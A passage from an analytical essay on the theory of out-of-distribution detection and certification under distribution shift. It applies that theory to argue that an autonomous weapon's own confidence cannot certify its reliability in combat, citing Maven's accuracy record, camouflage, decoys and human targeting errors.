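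A slightly simplified version of this construction also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. It held that detection is learnable if the class of classifiers is learnable in the ordinary supervised sense and, for each pair, contains a classifier that is nearly the best on both familiar and foreign data. In the counterexample, each classifier accepts everything between 0 and 1 except a single point. The class has a VC dimension of only 1 and contains a perfect classifier for every pair, because the excluded point can be wherever the foreign inputs are. But the learner can't find that point from familiar examples.

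Garov and Chaudhuri then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. It applies if the family lets familiar and foreign data divide arbitrarily large sets of inputs in every possible way. For example, there might be 3,000 possible inputs, 2,000 familiar and 1,000 foreign, with equal frequencies within each group. After 1,000 familiar examples, the learner has seen at most half of the familiar inputs. If it accepts all unseen inputs, it accepts every foreign one and has an error of α. If it rejects them all, it rejects at least half of the familiar data and has an error of at least (1 − α)/2. Mixing the two policies doesn't help on average over all possible divisions.

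With equal numbers of familiar and foreign inputs, the error is again at least 25 per cent. A learner with more examples could solve this case, but the family also contains cases with more inputs, so no fixed number of examples is enough for all of them. The theorem therefore rules out uniform learnability but not non-uniform learnability.

### Foreign data at a known distance

Detection can be learned if the learner knows that every foreign input is more than some distance τ from every input the familiar distribution can produce. The learner can then safely accept any input within τ of a training example.

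Suppose each input is a single number, τ is 0.2, and the training examples are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. The learner can accept everything from −0.1 to 0.6 and from 0.7 to 1.1. An input of 0.65 is 0.25 away from both 0.4 and 0.9. The familiar data may fill the whole range from 0 to 1, which would make 0.65 familiar, or they may form only small clusters around the three training examples, in which case 0.65 could be foreign. To be certain of accepting no foreign inputs, the learner has to reject 0.65.

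Additional familiar data can resolve this case. If the next training example is 0.6, the learner can accept everything up to 0.8, including 0.65. It may reject many familiar inputs at first, but it never accepts a foreign one as long as the assumed distance is correct.

If the learner also knows that the familiar data lie between 0 and 1, it can calculate how many examples it needs. It divides the range into five segments, each 0.2 wide, and accepts a whole segment if at least one training example falls in it. With N examples, the probability of missing any particular segment that contains at least 1 per cent of the familiar data is at most e^(−0.01N). There are at most five such segments, so the probability of missing at least one is at most five times that. With 461 examples, this falls below 5 per cent. There is then at least a 95 per cent chance that every missed segment contains less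 than 1 per cent of the familiar data, in which case the learner rejects at most 5 per cent of familiar inputs.

If the range is unknown, no fixed number of examples is enough, because the familiar data might form any number of widely separated clusters. Detection is still non-uniformly learnable, because the learner can keep drawing examples until nearly all the new ones fall in the region it already accepts.

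The number of examples needed grows rapidly with the number of features. Garov and Chaudhuri's proof covers the familiar region with small cubes, up to (2√n × R/τ)ⁿ of them for n features and a region of diameter R. With a diameter of 1 and a τ of 0.2, that is 10 cubes for one feature and 10¹⁵ for ten features, where the same guarantee would require about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ examples. That many examples is enough for any familiar distribution in a region of that size, so data that occupy only a small part of the region could need far fewer. But the calculation suggests that a distance assumption has limited use for raw images, and that a detector needs a small number of features that separate familiar from foreign inputs well.

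### Other assumptions that restore learnability

Garov and Chaudhuri also consider assumptions about the shape of the familiar region and the smoothness of the distributions:

| What the learner knows | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| The data don't overlap | No | No |
| Foreign data are more than τ away | Yes | If the familiar data have a known maximum extent |
| The data don't overlap, and the familiar or the foreign density changes gradually | Yes | If the familiar data have a known maximum extent |
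| The data don't overlap, and the familiar region is convex | No, with two or more features | No, with two or more features |
| The same, and the familiar data have a density | Yes | No, with two or more features, even with a known maximum extent |

A density that changes gradually helps the learner in almost the same way as a gap between familiar and foreign inputs. Suppose the foreign density is zero wherever familiar inputs occur and can rise by at most 1 per unit of distance. With a single feature, at most 1 per cent of foreign inputs then lie within 0.1 of any given familiar example, so the learner can accept inputs close to each example and make few mistakes. If the familiar density is the one that changes gradually, little of the familiar data can lie close to the foreign data, so the learner accepts only regions where training examples are dense. In both cases, the learner has to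 know in advance how quickly the density can change.

If the familiar region is convex, every point on a straight line between two familiar examples is also familiar, so a learner can accept the smallest convex shape that contains all its examples. This rule can fail however many examples the learner has. It fails, for instance, when the familiar region is a disc with 99 per cent of the probability exactly on its edge. A shape drawn around a finite number of examples touches the edge only at those examples, so the learner rejects at least 99 per cent of new familiar inputs.

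The last row excludes such distributions by requiring a density, which prevents any probability from lying exactly on the edge. The learner's shape then gradually takes in more of the familiar data. But the data can still be concentrated in a thin ring just inside the edge. The thinner the ring, the more examples the learner needs, so no fixed number is enough for every distribution with a density.

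### Benchmarks and the field

The impossibility theorems are consistent with the low error rates of some detectors on textures and plants. Unlearnability for a family means only that every algorithm does badly on some member of it, and a benchmark tests a few members. Garov and Chaudhuri note that many popular benchmarks, such as ImageNet with ImageNet-O as foreign data, have the kind of separation that their positive results assume. Fang and colleagues also show that far-OOD detection is learnable under suitable conditions, and that a nearest-neighbour detector can do it. They consider it an open question whether near-OOD detection is feasible, since some of those tasks may involve overlap.

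Separation is probably only part of the reason detectors succeed. Garov and Chaudhuri acknowledge that practical detectors differ from their algorithms and that their theory generally falls short of explaining the practical results. They suggest studying average cases. Their theorems let an adversary choose the hardest pair for each algorithm, which nobody does in an ordinary benchmark. This is a good reason to expect better results than the theorems guarantee, but a much weaker one when an attacker chooses the foreign inputs.

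A developer can use familiar data alone to check how often a detector rejects familiar inputs. If a finished detector accepts all of 59 new familiar examples, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that it rejects no more than about 5 per cent of familiar inputs. But the developer cannot use familiar data alone to check how often the detector accepts foreign inputs. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the assumed distance is wrong and all the foreign inputs are at 0.5. The learner accepts them all, because 0.5 is only 0.1 away from a training example. Its training data and its results on new familiar data would be the same if the assumption were true.

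A cautious developer could assume a smaller distance. With a τ of 0.05, the learner would reject 0.5, but it would also reject more familiar inputs and need more examples. In Garov and Chaudhuri's calculation, dividing the distance by four multiplies the number of cubes by about a million when there are ten features. Even with the smaller τ, foreign inputs could be closer than 0.05. To estimate the true distance, the developer needs foreign examples or knowledge about the objects, such as the fact that every foreign vehicle is at least a metre longer than any familiar one.

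Garov and Chaudhuri suggest giving the learner a batch of unlabelled inputs from the field, from which it might estimate the share that are foreign. But *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves an impossibility result for adjusting a detector without labels, because the detector can't tell from unlabelled data alone whether the familiar inputs have changed or foreign ones have arrived.

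Suppose a detector is set to reject 5 per cent of familiar inputs, but in the field it rejects 12 per cent of all inputs. The familiar vehicles may look different in winter, in which case the operator should lower the threshold until the detector rejects 5 per cent again. Alternatively, about 7 per cent of the inputs may be foreign, and the detector may be rejecting all of them. Lowering the threshold would then let many of those foreign inputs through. The paper gives a method for correcting the threshold that keeps a guarantee when the familiar data drift, but it also proves a limit on how many foreign inputs such a correction can detect.

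## Tests that certify a model or refuse to

A learner that may refuse a batch of new inputs can give a much stronger guarantee than one that always has to answer. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) defines an algorithm that trains a classifier, checks a batch of unlabelled new inputs, and then either certifies that the classifier's error on such inputs is low or refuses to. The new inputs may come from any distribution. This result is probably the best formal argument that a system can certify its own competence under shift, though it needs an assumption about the labels that the system can't check from the new inputs.

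### Soundness and completeness

The algorithm receives labelled examples from the old distribution and unlabelled ones from the new. The user chooses an error limit ε, such as 5 per cent, and a failure probability δ, such as 1 per cent. The algorithm must have two properties, each of which may fail with probability at most δ:

- Soundness: if it accepts, its classifier's error on the new distribution is at most ε.
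- Completeness: if the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones, it accepts.

Neither soundness nor completeness is worth much alone, since an algorithm could be sound by always refusing or complete by always accepting. With δ at 1 per cent, the algorithm certifies at most about one bad batch in 100, but most of its certificates could still be wrong if nearly all batches were bad.

The simplest version of the theory assumes that one rule of a known kind correctly labels every input, old or new. The rule might be a halfspace, which compares a weighted sum of the input numbers with a threshold and so has a flat boundary.

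### A boundary known to within an angle

Suppose the inputs are points on a plane, and the correct label depends on which side of a straight line through the origin a point lies. The old inputs are spread evenly in all directions. From the training examples, the algorithm finds a line that is almost certainly within 1 degree of the true one. Lines within 1 degree of the learned line disagree only inside two wedges, on opposite sides of the origin and each 2 degrees wide. They agree everywhere else, so the learned line almost certainly gives the correct label there.

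The algorithm then calculates the share of new inputs that fall in the wedges. For old inputs, the share is 4/360, or 1.1 per cent. If the share is also about 1 per cent for new inputs, the error can't be much higher than that, and the algorithm accepts. If the share is 30 per cent, the error could be as high as 30 per cent, so the algorithm refuses. A density detector would flag new inputs far from all the training data, but this algorithm doesn't refuse because of them if they lie outside the wedges.

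The wedges are an example of a disagreement region, and such regions grow quickly with the number of input features. With 10,000 features that follow independent bell curves, an uncertainty of 1 degree puts about 92 per cent of old inputs in the region. To reduce this to 1 per cent, the algorithm has to locate the boundary to within about 0.007 degrees, so its classifier can err on at most 0.004 per cent of old inputs.

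The method fails when the boundary can be anywhere. If the boundary is far from the origin, every training example may have the same label, which gives almost no information about the boundary's direction. New inputs could then lie beyond it without the algorithm detecting this. Klivans and colleagues show that using disagreement regions alone would require exponentially many examples in this case, so they add a second technique.

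### Matching moments

A moment is the average of a product of input numbers, such as x² or x₁x₂. The algorithm compares the moments of the new inputs with those of the old distribution, up to a chosen degree, and refuses if any differ too much. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels, written as +1 and −1, and uses the polynomial's sign as its answer.

This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial. If the difference is a + bx, its square is a² + 2abx + b²x², whose average depends only on the averages of x and x². When those averages match between the old and new data, two such polynomials that nearly agree on the old data also nearly agree on the new data.

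The correct rule jumps between −1 and +1, so it isn't a polynomial. The proof therefore needs two polynomials, one that is never above the rule and one that is never below it, with a small average gap between them on the old data. These bounds hold for every possible input, so the rule also lies between the two polynomials on the new data, and matching moments ensure that the average gap there is small too. The fitted polynomial is close to both bounding polynomials on the old data, so it must also be close to the rule on the new data.

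Checking moments also solves the problem of the distant boundary. If the moments match, the new inputs are concentrated around the origin in every direction, so very few can lie beyond the boundary. Giving the same answer every time is then nearly always right.

The number of moments grows fast. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels has about 16 billion moments of degree 4 or less.

### What these algorithms can certify

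The table gives some of the results, leaving out constants and minor factors. In it, d is the number of input features, and "Gaussian" means the features follow independent bell curves.

| Kind of rule | Old inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspace with its boundary through the origin | Gaussian, or one of a wider family of similar shapes | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Any halfspace, every label consistent with it | Gaussian | d to the power log(1/ε) |
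| Any halfspace, some labels inconsistent with it | Gaussian, or random values of ±1 | d to the power 1/ε² |
| Decision tree of size s | Random values of ±1 | d to the power log(s/ε) |

Real photographs fit none of these descriptions. For halfspaces through the origin, Klivans and colleagues note that a further test could check whether the old inputs have a suitable shape, so a developer wouldn't have to assume it.

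Certification is far harder than ordinary learning for some kinds of rule. Two examples are convex sets, where the positively labeled inputs form a convex region, and monotone functions, where changing a feature from −1 to +1 never turns a positive label negative. For both, Klivans and colleagues prove that any such algorithm needs at least 2^(0.04d) old or new examples when d, the number of features, is large enough. With 1,000 features, that is about a trillion.

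To see why for convex sets, suppose the new inputs all come from a long, fixed list of points drawn at random from the old distribution. A batch without repeats looks just like a new sample from the old distribution, so the algorithm has to accept it. But in a space with many dimensions, a flat cut can separate any listed point from all the others, so a convex region can leave out any selection of them. Each cut removes so little of the space that training examples rarely fall in the removed part, so the algorithm can't learn which listed points the region leaves out.

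### One rule for old and new data

In practice, no simple rule is right about every input. The theory allows for this with the λ from Ben-David and colleagues' bound, which is the lowest sum of error rates on old and new inputs that any single rule in the class achieves. If the best rule errs on 2 per cent of old inputs and 5 per cent of new ones, λ is 0.07. The certificate then guarantees an error of at most some multiple of λ, plus ε.

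For moment matching, Klivans and colleagues prove an error limit of 32λ + ε, which is already 96 per cent when λ is 0.03. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) reduces the limit to λ + ε by changing the condition the classifier must satisfy. For every rule in the class, the share of new inputs on which the classifier disagrees with the rule must be at most the rule's error on old data plus ε. An algorithm can check this without new labels. The limit follows from the rule whose errors on old and new data add up to λ. The classifier can be wrong on a new input only if it disagrees with this rule or the rule itself is wrong, so the classifier's error on new data is at most the rule's old error, plus ε, plus the rule's new error, which is λ + ε in total.

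The better formula still contains λ, which depends on the new labels. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm of this type can avoid an error of order λ. Their proof uses the two-worlds argument, with the correct labels reversed in one world.

The earlier vehicle recogniser, which detects only signature A, illustrates the effect. Suppose an enemy hides A on half of the military vehicles that show it (20 per cent of all vehicles) and fits false outlines to an equal number of civilian lorries. Half of all vehicles still show A, exactly as in training, so completeness requires the algorithm to accept, even though the recogniser's accuracy has fallen from 80 to 40 per cent. The certificate is still true, because λ is now 0.8 and the certificate guarantees only an error of at most 80 per cent plus ε, but it would badly mislead a user who assumed that λ was small.

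These results therefore don't contradict the impossibility theorems. The algorithm can refuse if the new inputs are unlike the old ones, as in Ben-David and colleagues' example with odd and even points, but it has no grounds to refuse if the labels change while the inputs look the same. Only the assumption of a small λ excludes that case. A small λ means that one rule fits both old and new data, which is the link that the two-worlds argument removes. Klivans and colleagues call their reversed-label construction contrived, which is fair for most natural shifts but less so for an attacker who is trying to break that link.

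### Abstaining on single inputs

Refusing a whole batch is wasteful if only part of it is unfamiliar. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) introduced PQ learning, in which the classifier can abstain on individual inputs. P is the old distribution and Q is the new one. With high probability, the classifier gives a wrong answer on at most a share ε of new inputs and abstains on at most a share ε of old ones. It may have to abstain on every new input if they are all unfamiliar, but its abstention rate on new inputs is at most its rate on old ones plus the total variation distance between P and Q.

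Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier that gets every training example right.
2. Look for another classifier of the same kind that agrees with the first on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the new inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree, and return to step 2 until no such classifier exists.

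Each round rejects more than a share ε of the new inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. When the algorithm stops, the first classifier is still wrong on at most a share ε of the new inputs. If it were wrong on more, the correct rule would qualify in step 2, since that rule is itself a classifier of the right kind and fits the training data, and the algorithm wouldn't have stopped.

Both the freedom to abstain and the batch of new inputs are necessary. Without a batch, an opponent who finds a single error can repeat it endlessly. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this with classifiers trained on eight lower-case handwritten letters. In one test, half of the new data were misclassified letters, repeated thousands of times with one pixel slightly changed. In another, half were capital letters. SelectiveNet, a method that learns from old data alone when to abstain, had an error rate of 77 per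 cent in the first test and 0.8 per cent in the second. A simple version of the batch method had low error in both and rejected few old letters.

Rejectron's guarantee holds even against an opponent who knows the training data and the classifier and picks every new input. But it assumes the opponent can't change which label is correct, so it doesn't cover the false outlines on the lorries.

The guarantee also needs a lot of data. With a VC dimension of 10, a million labelled old examples and a million unlabelled new ones, it limits errors to about 6.8 per cent and abstentions on old inputs to 3.4 per cent, with 95 per cent probability. Halving these limits takes roughly four times as much data, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in general. Guarantees are weaker when no rule is perfect. If the best rule errs on 2 per cent of both old and new inputs, no method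 can guarantee that errors and abstentions are both below 5 per cent.

Rejectron also has to find the classifier that best fits arbitrarily noisy labels, which is computationally hard even for simple families of classifiers. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, show that a learner that copes with noise in only one of the two classes is enough. Their algorithm first separates the inputs by predicted class, then looks within each group for inputs that clearly come from the new data.

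They explain the separation with four points on a circle. The old inputs are at north and south, the new data add east and west, and the correct boundary is some line through the centre. The labels at north and south don't determine those at east and west, so the classifier must abstain on the new points. But no line through the centre has north and south on one side and east and west on the other. If the classifier labels north and east positive, a line can separate those two, and another can do the same for south and west.

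In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that abstaining on single inputs and refusing a whole batch are equally hard, up to a polynomial factor, if the old data can have any distribution, although abstaining seems to require finer judgement. An algorithm that refuses a batch has in effect distinguished new inputs from old ones. Replacing the old inputs in a batch with new ones, one at a time, must at some step noticeably raise the chance of refusal. That step gives a weak test of whether an individual input is new, and the proof combines many such tests into a strong one.

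An efficient algorithm for certifying halfspaces with no assumptions about the old data would therefore also give an efficient way to learn DNF formulas, which has been an open problem in learning theory for decades. This makes such assumptions hard to avoid. The same paper offers one way to do without them: before seeing the new data, the learner chooses inputs and requests their correct labels. A developer with a simulator or a test range might be able to supply those labels.

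### Tolerating small shifts

The original moment test can refuse to certify a model because of a tiny change in the data. Suppose the average of x² is 1 on the old data, and the new data differs only in that one input in a million has x = 10,000. The average rises to about 101, and the algorithm refuses.

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) solves this by removing outliers. Its algorithm searches for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the new data than on the old. It then discards the inputs where the polynomial is largest, nearly all of which must be outliers, and repeats until no such polynomial remains. The resulting test accepts whenever the total variation distance between old and new inputs is at most a chosen value θ. This tolerance adds 2θ to the error limit, or 4 percentage points if θ is 0.02.

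The same technique gave the first efficient PQ learners for any halfspace and for decision trees, again with Gaussian or similarly simple old data. When labels are imperfect, the error limit is of order λ/η, where η is the permitted abstention rate on old inputs, so allowing fewer abstentions raises this limit. Goel and colleagues list the narrow range of old distributions as a limitation.

### Neural networks

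In *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) extended certification from flat boundaries and decision trees to neural networks that predict a number. The algorithm runs in polynomial time when the network has one hidden layer of smooth, S-shaped units and the training inputs are bounded and not too unevenly distributed.

The upper limit on running time is much higher for deeper networks. For a broad class that includes ReLU networks, it contains 2 to the power k√k × 2^(t−1)/ε, where k is the number of units in the first layer and t − 1 is the number of hidden layers. With 100 units, two hidden layers and an ε of 0.1, the exponent is 40,000, even without the constants. Nobody could run an algorithm that took anywhere near that long, though better algorithms may exist.

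The certificate also applies to the predictor that the algorithm itself trains, by a form of polynomial regression, not to a network that a developer has already trained. It requires a limit on how large the correct answers can be, including those for the new data. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that some such limit is necessary.

### What a certificate needs

Such certificates depend on four conditions. A hospital that reads scans in batches is more likely to meet them than a weapon in combat is.

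The developer must know a class of rules that contains a rule with low error on both old and new data. A larger class is more likely to contain such a rule but requires more examples. For a class with a VC dimension of a million, Goldwasser and colleagues' formula requires about 80 billion labelled examples, and as many unlabelled ones, to limit abstentions on old inputs to 5 per cent and errors on new ones to 10 per cent.

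The algorithm also requires a batch of new inputs before anyone relies on its answers. Even in the simple case of the two wedges, it would have to check 299 new inputs and find none in a wedge to establish with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 1 per cent fall there. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a system that has to answer immediately could still run the check daily and flag doubtful answers afterwards. This is useful for image moderation, where a picture can be removed later, but not where the first answer has irreversible effects.

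Conditions have to stay the same while the batch is collected and for as long as the certificate is in use. Suppose 0.5 per cent of inputs fall in the wedges before the weather changes and 8 per cent afterwards. A batch with 900 inputs from before the change and 100 from after it would have about 1.3 per cent in the wedges. An algorithm with a limit of 2 per cent would probably accept the batch, but the error could be as high as 8 per cent from then on.

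Finally, the system must be free to refuse, and a safe alternative must be available when it does. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), which applies selective abstention to imitation learning, concludes that guarantees under arbitrary shift require either structural assumptions or letting the system abstain on some inputs. The certificates described here need both. Completeness guarantees acceptance only when there is little or no shift, so an algorithm could refuse every batch under a large shift and still meet the definition.

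## The argument against letting a weapon's own confidence authorise fire

Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator, so armies want drones that can choose targets without one. The Pentagon expects jamming in any war over Taiwan, as Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and the author of a 2026 book on Maven, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. A firing threshold could then replace the operator's approval. The argument against this has four premises:

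1. Combat inputs will differ from the training and test data in ways that nobody listed beforehand.
2. At the moment of firing, the weapon has inputs but no labels.
3. Without an assumption about the shift, the inputs don't determine how reliable the weapon's answers are.
4. The weapon can't confirm that assumption from its own inputs.

If all four are true, passing the firing threshold doesn't certify that the weapon is reliable outside the conditions in which its developers checked its answers against labels.

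The lack of labels is hard to dispute, since a weapon that already had the correct label wouldn't need a classifier. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes an extreme case. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three people at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to the station and that it then chose its final target itself. The drone had a camera, stored images of the terrain and a small computer, but no antenna through which anyone could have corrected it. The published accounts don't mention a firing threshold.

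The third and fourth premises restate the two-worlds argument. In the earlier vehicle example, the weapon approved the same 260 vehicles whether 52 or 180 of them were civilian. Inputs can sometimes refute an assumption about the shift, but they can't confirm one.

Only the first premise depends on what war is like. If developers could list every condition in advance, they could certify the weapon by testing it on labelled data from each one. So how much the conclusion matters depends on the share of approvals that come from untested conditions. Suppose 95 per cent of approved targets are right in tested conditions, and accuracy in untested conditions could be anything. If 5 per cent of approvals come from untested conditions, between 4.75 and 9.75 per cent of all approvals are wrong. If 30 per cent do, the range is 3.5 to 33.5 per cent.

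### Maven in new places

Target recognition has had trouble with new conditions for decades. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Sensing the Threat* (2026) describes the automatic systems of the 1980s and 1990s as brittle and sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain.

Maven's developers first trained its algorithms largely on drone footage from the Middle East. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy collapsed in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine the algorithms couldn't recognise tanks or objects in snow, or tanks that had lost their turrets.

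The best-known accuracy figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Air Force Times describes them as figures for objects in general, while an April 2024 article on the news site Nordot describes them as figures for tanks, with the lowest in snow. An earlier news report, which UAS Vision reposted, covers Maven's first field trials in 2017.

| Conditions | Correct identifications | Source |
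|---|---|---|
| Middle East, 2017, a few days into the trials | about 60% | UAS Vision |
| Same trials, after just over a week and several software updates | about 80% | UAS Vision |
| Philippines, after training for the desert | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 10 to 30% | The Wire China |
| 2024 data, overall | about 60% | Air Force Times |
| 2024 data, bad weather or poor visibility | below 30% | Air Force Times |
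| 2024 data, human analysts | 84% | Air Force Times |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the objects and sensors differed and the scoring may have too. The human figure needs particular caution, because Manson says the Maven team struggled to judge its algorithms partly for lack of a human baseline. Even the latest figures are more than two years old.

They also measure only accuracy, not confidence. If Maven's confidence had also fallen to 30 per cent in the snow, a firing threshold of 0.9 would have blocked nearly every target. Maven's record is good evidence that combat data differ from training data, but it doesn't show that a threshold would have let the errors through. Of these cases, only the Air Force test has public figures for both accuracy and confidence.

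Anyone could have predicted snow in a Ukrainian winter, but the developers hadn't prepared the algorithms for it. Manson told Hendrix that militaries too often discover the worst cases in the field. Listing more conditions in advance would help, up to a point. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that a complex weapon can interact with its surroundings in too many ways for anyone to verify its behaviour under all possible conditions. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, add that testing is limited when the dataset isn't detailed enough, and that adding detail takes time and money.

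### Camouflage and decoys

The enemy can also create new conditions on purpose. In 2026 Russian forces began painting trucks with bold stripes, apparently to confuse the software in Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution". Pictures from 2023 show Russian aircraft with tyres on their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the tyres made it hard for many vision models to identify the aircraft as planes.

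It is unclear whether the stripes work. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia's “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says*, Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, says his drones will hit the vehicles however the Russians paint them. He has an obvious reason to say so. Even if he is right, we would learn little about the software, because operators still choose the target in most such attacks and, as Humphreys notes, a person can easily see through the disguise.

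Ihor Matviyuk has more direct experience of the software, as he runs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones. In March 2026 he told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. This is one developer's estimate, with no published count to support it. He also said that autonomous targeting is effective in large offensives, where the targets aren't camouflaged.

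When a recogniser misses military targets, a larger share of the targets it approves are wrong. Suppose it approves 90 of 100 military vehicles and 10 of 100 civilian ones, so 90 per cent of its approvals are right. If camouflage hides half of those 90, it approves 45 military and 10 civilian vehicles, and only 82 per cent of its approvals are right. The vehicles it still approves look the same as before, so its confidence in them doesn't change.

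Decoys directly cause weapons to approve fire on the wrong target. According to RFE/RL, Russia has painted outlines of submarines and aircraft on its bases to lure missiles onto empty concrete.

### Human overconfidence

People are overconfident too, and nobody can certify a soldier's judgement in unfamiliar conditions either. In the 2024 Pentagon data, human analysts were wrong 16 per cent of the time. Algorithms also sometimes notice what people miss. Manson told Hendrix that during Maven's early use in Somalia, an algorithm spotted someone hiding in the bushes whom no human had seen.

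Human control can also fail badly. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, an American missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people. People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that the military had taken the coordinates from outdated intelligence, and former military officials blamed humans, not AI, according to Air Force Times. The Pentagon had not given an official explanation when that article appeared.

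This is a good objection to the view that human approval makes a strike safe, but it doesn't support the firing threshold, because human error doesn't make the weapon's confidence any more reliable. If the early accounts are right, Minab shows the same problem in people, since a more careful look at the old file wouldn't have revealed the school. But the school had its own website, which somebody with time to search could have found and a drone with only its camera could not.

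Scharre also points out that an operator who approves each shot can stop when the weapon starts to go wrong, while an autonomous weapon may keep firing until it runs out of ammunition. Other weapons of the same type may fail in the same way at the same time. Suppose each of 100 operators has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a target. If their mistakes are independent, about 10 will be wrong, and the chance that 30 or more are wrong is far below one in a million. If 100 identical weapons all depend on one feature that has a 10 per cent chance of being misleading, the average number of errors is still 10, but there is a 10 per cent chance that all 100 are wrong. People's mistakes can also be linked, as when everyone works from the same outdated file, so the difference is one of degree.

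### Worst cases

The impossibility theorems prove that some shifts make any method fail, but most shifts may be milder. If a recogniser is deployed in a new region and nobody is trying to deceive it, an estimate from a method such as ATC is useful evidence for a commander.

A good average can include a few disastrous cases. If accuracy is 95 per cent under 19 shifts out of 20 and 25 per cent under the twentieth, it averages 91.5 per cent. A weapon that can't tell which shift it is facing may fire just as readily in the bad case.

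The objection is weakest when an opponent can look for the bad cases. Conn and colleagues warn that recognition systems may lead people to use disguise, camouflage and decoys. If so, a weapon's good record partly reflects the period before the enemy adapted to it. The objection may justify using estimates from unlabelled data where deception is unlikely, but it doesn't show that those estimates can certify the weapon's competence.

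### Cleared areas of sea

Some weapons work in settings where few things can go wrong. Hardly anything except a missile flies straight at a warship, low over the water and at very high speed, so a defensive gun may not need to recognise much. Scharre thinks militaries could probably use autonomous weapons lawfully against military vehicles in places without civilians, such as undersea, if they put tight enough limits on when and where the weapons operate.

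*Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses a similar argument that American planners make about a possible war in the Pacific. If commercial ships have had time to leave a section of sea, everything that remains is probably hostile, so an algorithm that detects objects without identifying them may be good enough. A miss would also hit water, whereas in a city it could hit civilians.

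This objection limits the conclusion the most, because clearing an area removes much of the uncertainty about what the weapon will meet. But the assurance comes from whoever cleared the area. If 95 hostile ships and 5 others are present, a weapon that fired at every ship would be right 95 per cent of the time without recognising anything. If 50 others had stayed, it would be right 66 per cent of the time. The weapon's confidence might be the same in both cases, because a fishing boat that it mistakes for a warship looks the same however many fishing boats are present.

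Conditions at sea also vary. Manson reports that spray on the lens of a boat's only camera could make an algorithm lose track of a ship. The attacker's own vessels may be nearby. Large fixed targets on land, which Air Force Times suggests may suit Matviyuk's description of uncamouflaged offensives, can be close to civilians. The school in Minab was less than 100 yards from a naval installation.

### Better models

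Recognition software keeps improving. Maven's accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points in little more than a week in 2017. In Ukraine, its detection scores began to recover after contractors retrained the algorithms on new images, including some of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv. A Maven algorithm has since recognised a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, although Manson says that accuracy at sea is still lower than anyone would like.

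*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the platform built around these algorithms has improved dramatically since a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024. In those exercises, about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. This comparison measures productivity, and the article gives no accuracy figures. Human analysts are still responsible for checking the AI's labels.

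The recovery in Ukraine fits the argument, because it depended on new images from the place where the algorithms had failed. Retraining and testing on such images turns an unfamiliar condition into a validated one, but takes time. Humphreys expects a classifier to need thousands of pictures of the striped trucks, after which the Russians could change the pattern. If retraining takes 10 days, the weapon is out of date half the time when the pattern changes every 20 days, and all the time when it changes every 10.

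A better model might escape this cycle by recognising a truck in any paint, as people do. That would make many of the shifts in this section harmless, and a weapon with such a model could be much more reliable than Maven was. But some labels don't depend on appearance, so better vision can't determine them. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's Military Academy, told RFE/RL that nobody would want an algorithm trained on military buses to extend its detections to school buses. If an army starts carrying troops in ordinary buses, two identical-looking buses may have different correct labels.

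Developers also have to find out whether a new model is better in the conditions that matter. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut its department-wide testing and evaluation of major weapons. It also reports that autonomous drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine proved error-prone and easy to jam, which suggests that even basic field conditions can surprise developers.

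### A second monitor

A designer could add another neural network that checks the recogniser and blocks doubtful shots. If both networks receive the same images, together they form one larger program that turns an image into a decision to fire or not. When the images are the same in two worlds, that program approves firing on the same vehicles in both.

The second network can still prevent some errors. Suppose each network wrongly approves 10 of 100 civilian lorries. If their mistakes are unrelated, both approve only about 1 of the 100. If the same lorries fool both, for example because both networks learned to associate forest clearings with launchers, both approve the same 10. Labelled tests can measure this overlap in validated conditions, but the overlap may change under a new shift. Combining monitors isn't enough by itself. In the runway tests by Dario and colleagues, three quite different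 monitors together stopped slightly less than half of the network's errors.

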